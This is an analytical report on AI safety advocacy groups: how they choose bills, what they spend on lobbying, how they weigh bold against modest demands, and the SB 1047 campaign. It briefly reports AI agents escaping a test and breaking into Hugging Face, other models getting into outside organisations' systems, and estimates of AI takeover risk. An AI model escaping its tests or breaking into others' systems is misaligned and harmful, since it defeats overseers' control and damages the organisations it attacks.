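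Encode also makes its requests in stages. It first asks legislators to require the whole industry to do something that a few AI companies already do voluntarily, such as publishing a safety plan. Tougher rules can follow if the risks grow. A statement on Encode's website likewise favours measures that "really improve safety without meaningfully increasing restriction", such as transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

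SB 53 mostly fits the preference for easy requests, except in its coverage of AI models that companies use internally and haven't released. Revanur says industry lobbyists tried to remove those models from the bill and Encode fought to keep them in. So the preference helps Encode choose which bill to start with, and its staff then ask for more during negotiations.

### Green-Lowe's rule: quality times power

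In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts, Green-Lowe puts the expected value of AI governance work at roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of the ideas and P is the power of the advocacy behind them. If P is close to zero, better ideas achieve almost nothing. He lists many "orphaned" policies that researchers have proposed but nobody in politics has taken up.

The formula is mainly an argument about how the field should divide its staff. If quality rises in proportion to the number of researchers, and power in proportion to the number of advocates, then Green-Lowe's counts of 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates give a product of about 11,300. Splitting the same people evenly would give about 16,700, nearly 50% more. An even split is best only if both kinds of work bring equal returns. If research reaches diminishing returns sooner, as Green-Lowe believes, the field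 should have more advocates than researchers.

The formula is less useful to a group choosing between bills, because the group's power differs from bill to bill and can change suddenly. Green-Lowe wasn't especially optimistic that Congress would soon pass the licensing system that the Center for AI Policy wanted. He mainly planned to have the text written and the staffers briefed by the time a crisis came. Under such a plan, P stays small for years and then jumps, so the group has to survive until it does. The Center for AI Policy closed the year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Groups that press one maximal demand are making a similar bet on a future jump in P.

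Green-Lowe's advice about co-sponsors is meant to keep AI safety from becoming one party's cause. He also tells groups to check that the open letters they sign don't insult either party, and to hire from whichever party is underrepresented on their staff. He thinks advocates were careless to push for President Biden's executive order on AI, which only one party supported and Donald Trump later repealed. One reader of his posts replied that Congress had looked unlikely to act soon, and that the order had at least drawn attention to safety testing.

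Most bills need 60 votes in the US Senate, so a group that ignores Green-Lowe's advice about bipartisan support will usually lose there anyway. The advice matters more at an early stage, when a bill may have one enthusiastic author and no backers from the other party. A group that follows it strictly at that stage lets the less interested party decide which bills the group may endorse.

The Center for AI Policy acted broadly in line with this advice. It cultivated offices in both parties and endorsed about a dozen bills. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists a former legal fellow of the Senate Democratic Steering Committee and a former chief of staff to two Republican congressmen among the group's outside lobbyists.

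### Groups that choose a territory

Other groups narrow their choices by limiting where they work or which issues they cover. ARI works on all kinds of AI policy in Washington, the Secure AI Project works in state legislatures, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund focuses on chips and national security. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy, in a guide for donors, traced the Action Fund's priorities to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang.

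That is a sympathetic outsider's account. The closest the three groups have come to a joint rule is the letter they sent the Senate in September 2026. In it, they say which federal laws they would consider too weak, such as one without compulsory outside audits, but not which of the many narrower bills they would spend time on.

A group's territory only loosely limits which proposals it presses. The Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047 in 2024, although that was a state bill about model safety and had little to do with chips. ARI's territory hardly narrows its choices, since nearly any AI bill falls within it. ARI needs a large staff to cover that much, and the former employee says it has built the biggest team in the field.

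### What tax law and funders allow

American tax law treats research more generously than lobbying. Donors to a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can deduct their gifts, but lobbying may make up only a limited part of the charity's work. Many charities choose a fixed spending test, which lets them spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 of their yearly budget, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity with a $2 million budget may spend $250,000 on lobbying, with no more than a quarter of that going to urging the public to contact legislators.

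Under this test, a charity uses its lobbying allowance when it asks a senator to vote for a particular audit bill. Publishing a balanced study of AI audits doesn't use the allowance, and commenting on an agency's draft regulation generally doesn't either. A charity therefore has a reason to save its lobbying for a few bills and do other kinds of work on the rest.

A social welfare organisation, under section 501(c)(4), may lobby without limit, but its donors get no tax deduction. Many AI safety groups therefore have one organisation for research and another for lobbying. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, for instance, has been on the federal lobbying register since September 2023 as a nonprofit with "a social welfare purpose". Foundations, donor-advised funds and company matching schemes often can't give to 501(c)(4) organisations, which the former employee estimates rules out about 38%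 of American giving.

That leaves these groups dependent on a few funders. From public grant lists, the former employee guesses that direct advocacy gets about 2.5% of AI safety funding, or some $20 million a year, though he thinks the share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%. The lists show Open Philanthropy, then the field's best-known large funder, backing only one lobbying group, ARI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported several, including the Center for AI Policy and Encode.

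Green-Lowe and the former employee blame the Center for AI Policy's closure partly on funders. Green-Lowe argues that most large funders are staffed by academic researchers who undervalue political work, and that these funders assess grants too informally. The former employee adds that some funders worry clumsy advocacy could make AI a partisan issue or entrench a bad law. Funders with these worries would favour groups with modest requests and experienced staff.

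But the case doesn't show that funders punished the group for asking for too much. The former employee admits that the group hired too fast, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Two members of the founding team left early. When he showed his account to people who knew the funding world, several told him that these problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy, so he gave the problems more weight.

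The former employee says he knew of no other advocacy group still developing detailed licensing legislation, so when the group closed after losing a few grants, that proposal had no lobbyist. He suggests that small donors fund advocacy where foundations can't, or give to political committees connected with the groups, which would involve them in election spending.

### Legislators, calendars and partners

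An advocacy group needs a legislator to introduce its bill. Green-Lowe says most politicians want to back ideas that look likely to win, so advocates have to bring evidence of support as well as arguments. Once a legislator agrees, the proposal becomes partly hers. Revanur says many of the decisions about SB 1047 and SB 53 followed from Senator Scott Wiener's choices, even though Encode took part in the discussions. A group may therefore press its second-best idea because a capable legislator wants to sponsor it.

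Encode and the Secure AI Project spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. They were supporting a Republican's bill to require companies that run AI chatbots to write and publish safety plans. The Examiner presents the campaign as a left-wing effort in conservative states, while Revanur describes Encode's work with conservatives as an alliance of people with different ultimate aims. The groups had found a member of the majority party willing to sponsor the bill, though that doesn't settle which description is right.

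Legislative calendars also limit how many bills a small group can handle. Utah's legislature meets for 45 days from January. Nebraska's meets for 60 working days in even-numbered years. California's legislators introduce most bills by February and finish voting at the end of August in even-numbered years. A group that wants a bill in all three states needs three texts and three sponsors before the new year, and will then have hearings in different capitals in the same weeks. In Congress, bills that haven't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act will need someone to introduce it again.

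Encode's lobbying spending seems to have tracked the legislative calendar. Congress.wiki, a site that compiles lobbying disclosures, lists a total of $90,000 over three filings. Encode reported $50,000 of that for the quarter that ended the day before the Senate voted down the moratorium.

Partners also influence what a group works on. Encode and ARI help run a coalition against preemption, and a colleague of Revanur's leads monthly calls with its hundreds of members. An ally who helped with Encode's issue may later want help with her own, and Encode would risk losing her if it always refused. Revanur admits that agreeing on what to support is harder than agreeing on what to oppose. She relies on trust built in earlier fights to get past such disagreements.

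### What groups report spending

Federal law requires organisations that lobby Congress to report every quarter what they spent and which issues they worked on. California publishes the names of a bill's sponsors. This table combines these records for 2025 and 2026 with the Nebraska figures.

| Group | Record | Sum reported | AI bills named | Main ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Federal report, April–June 2025 | $50,000 | 3, including the defence bill | Stop Congress overriding state AI laws |
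| ARI | Total since April 2024, as Legis1 gives it | $2.81 million | Spread over several firms' reports | Enforceable federal standards that leave states free to go further |
| A registrant in Dover, Delaware | Federal report, April–June 2026 | — | 18 by title, plus the defence bill | Preparation for extreme risks from superintelligence |
| Encode and Secure AI Project | Nebraska records, January to mid-March 2026 | Nearly $50,000 together | 1 | Published safety plans |
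| Encode, Secure AI Project and the California affiliate of Economic Security Project Action | California sponsor list for SB 53, 2025 | None: sponsor lists have no sums | 1 | Published safety plans and whistleblower protection |

ARI is by far the biggest spender here. Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, put ARI's total spending at $2.81 million when ARI hired another outside firm in January 2026. That averages about $400,000 a quarter over the seven quarters to the end of 2025, eight times what Encode reported for the spring of 2025.

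The Dover entry comes from a *Lobbying Report* (2026) that Jeffrey Starr signed in July. Its 18 titles cover whistleblowers, incident reporting, model testing and many chip export bills, and it also lists funding for research on controlling AI. Seven lobbyists, including two former members of Congress, worked on these issues. They probably spent most of the quarter on a few bills and raised the rest only in passing, since equal time for every bill would have left little for each. The form has no field for recording which bills got the most time.

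AI companies spend much more on lobbying than safety groups do. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI work across all clients in 2025. Not all of this spending opposes the safety groups, since Anthropic lists AI safety standards among the issues it lobbies on.

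These records leave out a lot:

- Federal reports don't cover state campaigns like the one in Nebraska, unless a group uses an optional accounting method based on the tax rules. Encode doesn't use it, so its federal figures leave out much of its most important work.
- A group lists the bills it lobbied on but needn't say whether it was for or against them. The "main ask" column therefore relies partly on what the groups have said elsewhere.
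- There is one sum for the whole quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000, with no breakdown by bill.
- Groups sort their work under broad headings such as defence or trade. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than a quarter of federal lobbyists worked at least partly on AI in 2025, but nobody can tell from the forms how much of their time it took.
- Outside firms report separately for each client, as Neil Hill Global Strategies does for ARI. A group's own report should already include what it pays them, so anyone who adds the two together counts the same money twice.
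- Research, press work and appeals to the public don't count as lobbying contacts. A group can therefore change a senator's mind through her local newspaper and have nothing to report.

Lobbying disclosure forms list dollar amounts and subjects, but a small group's main resource may be one person whom a committee aide trusts. Encode named two lobbyists in its 2025 report, and the $50,000 figure gives very little indication of how well they knew the offices they visited.

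### Choosing to hold back

In 2025, after OpenAI subpoenaed it, Encode made its best-known decision to hold back. Encode had filed its brief in the Musk lawsuit early that year and was also pressing SB 53. OpenAI no longer formally opposed the bill, but Revanur says it was lobbying against it behind the scenes. The subpoena reached Calvin at home late in the summer, when the bill was close to passing. OpenAI also sent one to Encode's corporate address, which Revanur says is normally the only place such papers go. OpenAI called this routine litigation.

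The subpoena disrupted Encode's work at the busiest point of the campaign. Its staff took precautions because they worried that OpenAI would get their text messages, or that their conversations with legislators about the bill would leak.

Encode went public in October, after Newsom had signed SB 53, when Calvin told the story on Twitter. It drew about six million views and a published reply from Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive. Revanur later called the tactic well below the standards OpenAI should hold itself to, but also said the company had reasonable concerns about collusion and wanted to be a force for good. Her interviewer at 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi, thought this looked like appeasement by people who had been frightened. Revanur answered that she had wanted the public to know about the incident without ruling out later cooperation.

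By May 2026, OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois bill, including its outside audits. Revanur feels somewhat vindicated, but she doesn't claim that Encode's restraint caused the change. She also credits OpenAI employees who objected to the company's lobbying, and a realisation that fighting every bill wasn't working. If pressure moved the company, the six million views may have mattered as much as the polite statement, but nobody can separate their effects because the two came at the same time.

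Encode was probably right to show restraint, because it had already hurt OpenAI by publicising the subpoena and still had to deal with the company's lobbyists in other states. Restraint would have been a bad choice if Encode had needed to deter other companies from sending similar subpoenas, since a mild response gives them less reason to hold back.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, withdrew a bill earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it in the coming session, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The bill would require AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report incidents, and it would legally protect employees who revealed problems.

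Keith gives no reason for the withdrawal, so it could have been a tactical choice or a defeat. Either way, withdrawing a bill spares colleagues a difficult vote and lets its author change the text. Fiefia says Utah's lawmakers are now considering compulsory audits, and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. But withdrawal also means at least a year without the law, which isn't short by Fiefia's own standard. He told the same panel that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" when he criticised a proposal to block state laws for that long.

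### Specialise, or share an agenda?

The main argument for specialising is that it takes a long time to learn an issue and the people who decide it. Suppose keeping up with one issue takes 100 hours a year, and five groups each follow the same five issues, for a total of 2,500 hours. If each group took a different issue, they would spend 500 hours in total, and the 2,000 hours saved would amount to roughly one more full-time advocate, which is a useful gain in a field this small. A specialist also makes more claims that a staffer can check, which is how a reliable group earns trust.

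Specialists can also reach different people. A Republican on a defence committee may want to hear from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund about chips but have no interest in Encode's work with bereaved parents. And if one group's approach fails, the others haven't all made the same mistake.

But dividing up the work leaves gaps when a group closes, as happened with licensing. Legislators also have to work out what the field wants. An office that hears about audits from one group, whistleblowers from another and export controls from a third may reasonably conclude that none of them is urgent. With a common agenda, each group can tell the office that the others have the same top priority. The coalition against preemption had this advantage over its divided opponents in the moratorium fight.

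When groups share an agenda, every member can block whatever it dislikes, so the list tends to shrink to proposals nobody minds. Groups with very different aims can agree to oppose a moratorium without settling what a good law would contain. They would find it much harder to agree to put off whistleblower protection for a year so that everyone could work on audits, because some group has spent years on whistleblower protection and has funders who expect results.

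Advocacy groups would probably do best to agree on a short list of what they will all refuse, and let each group specialise in what it proposes. The September letter comes close to this, since it sets minimum terms for a federal law and leaves its signatories to pursue their own bills. The arrangement is hard to maintain when a senator offers one group most of what it has worked for in a bill that breaks the common terms. That group must then disappoint either its allies or the senator it spent years persuading.

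## Should advocates ask for what they think is needed or for what can pass?

A group that thinks advanced AI could kill everyone has to decide how much to tell lawmakers about that risk and how much action to ask for. These are separate decisions, though arguments about bold and cautious advocacy often treat them as one. A group can describe a risk of extinction and ask only for incident reports.

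### The case for the full demand

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for telling lawmakers everything in "A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger", posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2025. His main point is that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so an advocate who mentions extinction apologetically teaches them that it is an embarrassing thing to believe. He argued that they are more likely to respond seriously if the advocate treats it as a serious danger, which Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies also acknowledge. Soares began meeting congressional staff in the summer of 2023, and their response helped persuade him to write a book for the public with MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

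Soares wanted the supporters of SB 1047 to say openly that it addressed a danger of extinction, and to draft the bill accordingly. He recalls telling them that this would make the bill less likely to pass but would improve the public debate, though he concedes that hindsight may have coloured his memory. One reader replied that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and asked which opponents it would have won over. Soares had no firm view on whether the stricter bill would have passed. He thought the actual bill had given people the false idea that annual safety reports could more or less deal with the problem.

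In the same exchange, Soares argued that advocates reduce their future credibility when they talk to a congressional office only about AI-assisted biological weapons and leave out the possibility of humans losing control of AI. He thinks staff may lose patience when the same people come back a year later to say that everyone is on course to die. Staff may also notice at the first meeting that the speaker is holding something back.

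Soares's argument is plausible for a group that hid its view, since a lawmaker who finds out should trust it less. But if a group tells her at the start that it fears extinction and sees incident reporting as a first step, it can ask for more next year without contradicting itself. The argument is therefore a good reason not to hide the danger, but only a weak reason not to make a small request.

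The better argument for a large request is that small ones won't prevent the disaster. MIRI wants governments to agree to halt the race to superintelligence and to check each other's compliance. In November 2025, its technical governance team published a draft international agreement that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require monitoring of all but small clusters of AI chips. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about twenty times that much computing to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so governments would have to stop work that AI companies regard as routine.

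Estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, show why the size of the remedy matters so much. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, reports that Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world tries no harder than it does today, and at about 19% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. He had earlier put the second figure at 7%. These are one person's tentative guesses, so any comparison based on them is rough. Suppose a modest law would cut the risk by two percentage points and has a 50% chance of passing, for an expected reduction of one point. An agreement that cut the risk by 26 points would need only about a 4% chance of success to match that.

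Someone who thinks the modest law would do nothing should prefer the agreement however unlikely it is, which is close to MIRI's view, while someone who puts the chance of such an agreement at 1% should prefer the law. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about AI and diplomacy, and could agree completely about how lawmakers form opinions of advocates.

The Future of Life Institute made the large demand easier to support by leaving out policy details. Its Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. Early signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The list shows legislators that the demand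 has supporters from both parties. But the statement doesn't specify a computing limit or a means of enforcement, so its signatories haven't had to agree on what a bill should contain.

### The case for modest steps

CeSIA's head shares most of Soares's views but has experienced the drawbacks of acting on them. Technical and diplomatic bodies invite CeSIA partly because it looks like a serious institution, and groups that only campaign hit a "glass ceiling" there. In the essay, CeSIA's head therefore accepts some restraint in a first meeting if the official can adopt a useful recommendation without believing in catastrophe.

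The same essay shows how that restraint becomes a habit. CeSIA took the page about risks off its website to look more institutional, which its head now regrets. About ten civil society organisations sent an international consultation a joint submission that named no specific risk, although most of them had signed a call for international red lines on AI. The drafters feared that officials who disagreed about a risk would stop reading. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission. Its head also thinks that if nobody has explained the reason for a recommendation, officials drop it once it becomes inconvenient.

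The strongest practical argument for modest steps is that they build relationships. A legislator who has passed a reporting rule with a group's help has some reason to take the group's next call. Modest laws also set precedents. After California's SB 53 required developers to publish safety plans, legislators in other states could point to a law that companies were already following.

Arms control illustrates both the value and the danger of a partial measure. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but the three governments kept testing underground, and public pressure for a complete ban faded. Diplomats didn't finish a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it still isn't in force.

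In a House of Lords debate on superintelligence, a speaker raised a more encouraging precedent, in remarks reproduced by Westminster Brief. In the 1980s Baroness Warnock's committee on fertility treatment proposed a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory, long before scientists could keep one alive for that long. The limit was absolute, but it left nearly all existing research alone. A ban on superintelligence would be similar if legislators could define it so that it left current AI alone.

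In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence in the United States. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would ban AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. It would also pause the development of any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department has hired staff and written safety rules. People who recklessly break some of the provisions could face 20 years in prison.

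Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. Supporters of the bill may not mind, since they want to pause today's most advanced work anyway, but a senator who has told her constituents that the ban covers only future technology would. A large demand therefore risks a group's reputation for good judgement as well as its popularity, because it needs more legal text, which gives critics more places to find a mistake.

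### ControlAI's count in the British Parliament

ControlAI has kept the best public records of any group campaigning on extinction risk. It began briefing British legislators in late 2024, when it had no contacts in Parliament. Its staff explained the danger to each legislator individually, then asked them to sign a short statement.

The statement is blunter about the danger than about the remedy. It warns of "the risk of extinction from AI" and says superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, but it calls only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which the government had already promised. ControlAI itself wants a ban. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that its staff argued for one once legislators understood the issue better.

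García Martínez, who led the briefings, held more than 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were introductions, and in 126 of those she met the legislator in person rather than only staff. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the sample, the Lords 35%, and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

When ControlAI first showed the statement to staffers and MPs, they told her, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it". She kept the word because she wanted far more evidence before giving up a central message than a minor one. The first ten supporters were the hardest to find. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues, and each new signature took less work.

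lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that the statement had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster. About three staff members worked on the British campaign. Of the legislators it met who weren't already supporters, roughly 48.5% signed after the meeting. At that rate, the campaign's 160 or so meetings would have produced only about 78 signatures, even if each had been with a new person. Dozens of legislators must therefore have signed by email or before a meeting began, which fits García Martínez's account of support spreading between colleagues.

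The comparison with eight other British campaigns favours ControlAI less than its signature rate suggests. ControlAI collected about 94 signatures a year, against about 45 for Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, but ControlAI's total includes devolved legislators and peers. It had only about 46 MPs after 16 months. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the European Union, persuaded 87 MPs in about a year. That campaign had a sympathetic press and a popular cause, while few MPs had heard of ControlAI's subject, so ControlAI's result is still notable.

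The study was written by members of a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI. They disclose this and let ControlAI comment on the draft. Their figures come largely from ControlAI, although the list of supporters is public. The conversion rate covers only legislators who agreed to a meeting, who were presumably more open to the subject than those who ignored the invitation.

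The campaign then asked for more, and fewer legislators publicly joined each of its later requests than had signed the statement:

| Date | Request | Public backing | Government's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| From late 2024 | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI, in a statement that names extinction | 125 legislators by May 2026 | No general AI bill by the end of November 2026 |
| March 2026 | Emergency powers to shut down data centres and AI systems | 11 MPs as co-sponsors | Rejected the idea of a kill switch |
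| September 2026 | A ban on developing, deploying or operating superintelligence | More than 70 MPs and peers | Declined to support the bill |

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed the emergency powers as an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. On 8 September he introduced the ban, which ControlAI had drafted, and three days later more than 70 legislators asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The lists in the table may not contain the same people, and co-sponsoring an amendment is different from signing a letter. But many legislators evidently found the ban acceptable after hearing the case for regulation.

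It is less clear how much each of them wants a ban. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Baroness Luciana Berger, who leads the parliamentary campaign, says that success for her would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. She also wants guardrails and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. A minister could give her much of that while letting AI companies carry on as before.

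None of this had become law by the end of November 2026. ControlAI had focused on backbenchers, but ministers control most of Parliament's time. lgonza counts about one documented meeting between ControlAI and a minister from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI for industry and its allies. Alex Sobel's bill also had poor prospects from the start. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes bills from individual members mainly as a way to raise awareness and pressure the government.

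ControlAI's results are good evidence that a small group can talk to legislators about extinction without losing access to them. They are weaker evidence that advocates should make the largest possible demand, because most of the signatures supported a request for something the government had already promised.

### What experiments suggest about large and small requests

Moderate groups might gain when a more extreme group makes them look reasonable, or lose when it discredits the whole movement. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change (*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, 2022). In each experiment, all participants read the same description of a moderate group, and some also read about a radical group in the same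 movement. Those who had read about radicals found the moderates less radical, identified with them more and supported them more.

Radical tactics, such as destroying property, made moderate groups look more reasonable, but a radical agenda alone didn't. ControlAI and MIRI make radical demands but pursue them with briefings, books and letters. On this evidence, their demands wouldn't make Encode or ARI look more reasonable, or obviously harm them.

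In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that offering a weaker policy can reduce support for a stronger one. The stronger policy was a carbon tax, which cuts emissions substantially but costs people money. The weaker one was a "nudge" that costs little and does less, such as enrolling households in green energy unless they opt out. Across six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking, support for the tax fell when the researchers also offered the nudge. They attribute this to the nudge giving people false hope of solving the problem cheaply.

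This is the best experimental support for Soares's complaint about annual safety reports. But when the researchers told participants how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, the effect disappeared, and support for the nudge didn't fall. A group asking for safety plans could likewise tell legislators how much danger would remain after companies published them.

Neither study is about AI. Both measured the opinions of people who had no long relationship with the group asking and faced no lobbyists afterwards. A legislator who has just passed a reporting law may have a further reason to refuse a stronger one, since she has already spent a year on the subject.

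Older experiments on requests to individuals support both starting with a small request and starting with a large one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966) found that 76% of householders who had agreed to display a small sign about safe driving later accepted a large, ugly one, compared with 17% of those approached for the first time. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1975) first asked students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years, and everybody refused. Half of them then agreed to take some young offenders to the zoo for an afternoon, compared with 17% of students who heard only the smaller request.

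ControlAI's campaign moved from a statement to a ban, following Freedman and Fraser's order of a small request before a larger one. Demanding a treaty and then retreating to audits would follow Cialdini's order, in which the larger request comes first. In Cialdini's experiment, the retreat worked best when the same person made both requests in quick succession, so the experiment offers little support for having MIRI ask for a halt and ARI ask for audits months later.

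Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested directly whether talk of extinction distracts people from other harms of AI. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, they report three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more.

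That removes one common objection to Soares's advice, because a group that talks about extinction probably won't make its listeners care less about chatbots and deepfakes. The experiment didn't test whether the same headlines make people trust the speaker, or whether legislators react as the public does.

### Did the summer's incidents make large demands respectable?

After OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had got into the systems of three organisations. By the end of September, legislators in London and Washington had introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) connects the British bill to these incidents.

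But the incidents can't explain everything. Alex Sobel was already working with ControlAI on the shutdown amendment in March, and ControlAI had collected its 125 signatures by May. The incidents seem to have helped people who already had a text and a sponsor. In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel called the danger "an early warning shot" and urged the government to put AI safety on the agenda of its coming G20 presidency.

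CeSIA's head had doubted that a warning shot would do much good. The essay sets three conditions, drawn from the activist Holly Elmore, for an incident to change people's minds. It has to match what they already thought would be a sign of danger, they have to recognise it quickly, and it has to point to an obvious next step. The essay cites Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials earlier in 2026. Mythos helped in discussing cyberattacks when CeSIA met ministers' advisers, but the advisers went no further, and some asked whether it was all hype.

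Burnham did go further on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and that the world was near a dangerous tipping point. He proposed an international agreement that would keep humans in control of AI, require openness from developers and let independent experts check how they manage risks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he also found it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had risen as an issue since he took office in July.

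But Burnham didn't adopt the ban. The only bill his office named was the cybersecurity bill, whose description covers reporting duties and fines but no power to shut AI systems down. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in September his government had also left room for narrower measures on national security. The previous prime minister had promised AI legislation before any of this happened, so Burnham may simply have been returning to an old commitment, though an advocate could take his response as proof that asking for a ban produces something smaller.

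In the United States, the large demand has supporters in Congress but no clear route into law. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, said in November that a pause and a ban should be at the top of her party's agenda from the first day of the new Congress. Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Even with the support of all 56 Democrats in the incoming Senate, the bill would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 required to end debate, and then Trump's signature. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

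The change among AI companies may matter more, because a legislator who wants to slow AI down can now cite the head of a company that builds it. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company stopped training. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", and a second part in November set out principles for legislation. These include testing, auditing, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of frontier development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

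Amodei's proposals still fall well short of what MIRI or Sanders wants, because he would manage the pace of development rather than stop it. His essays could weaken the case for a halt if legislators treat them as an adequate answer, the way participants in the carbon-tax experiments treated the nudge.

It is harder to tell whether the people who asked early have gained standing. Alex Sobel's case is mildly encouraging. Within a week of introducing the ban, he presented a report as chair of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The report calls for a general AI law with a single oversight body and lighter duties for low-risk systems, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. His support for the larger demand evidently didn't stop the cross-party committee from agreeing on a moderate one, though the committee must have done most of its work on the report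 before he introduced his bill.

The groups themselves can point to fewer results. Before his November warning, Burnham spoke to Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he based his case on a letter from the government's AI Security Institute. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May, before Burnham took over, but his announcement doesn't mention the group. Officials in a hurry apparently turn to people with inside knowledge of the models, even when outsiders warned of the danger first.

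The early warnings were also hard to check. MIRI predicted extinction without a date, and a sceptic can describe the July break-ins as ordinary security failures. Anthropic blamed its own incidents on a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, which had left supposedly isolated systems connected to the internet. CeSIA's head advises safety groups to publish specific predictions that they can point to after events happen. For example, if a group had emailed a Senate aide in 2025 to predict that an AI agent would escape a test and attack another company, it could now show her that email as evidence.

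## What did the campaign for California's SB 1047 cost, and what did it lead to?

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. California's legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. Critics say the backers of SB 1047 overreached, lost lawmakers' trust and provoked an industry into organising against them. Sneha Revanur of Encode, which co-sponsored both bills, says the defeat of SB 1047 made SB 53 possible.

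### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener took up the subject partly because of "AI salons" in San Francisco, where researchers and entrepreneurs discussed the technology's future. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, which told the backers' side of the story from anonymous sources, credits much of the bill's detail to its three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and the California affiliate of Economic Security Project Action. The affiliate contributed a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who can't afford their own.

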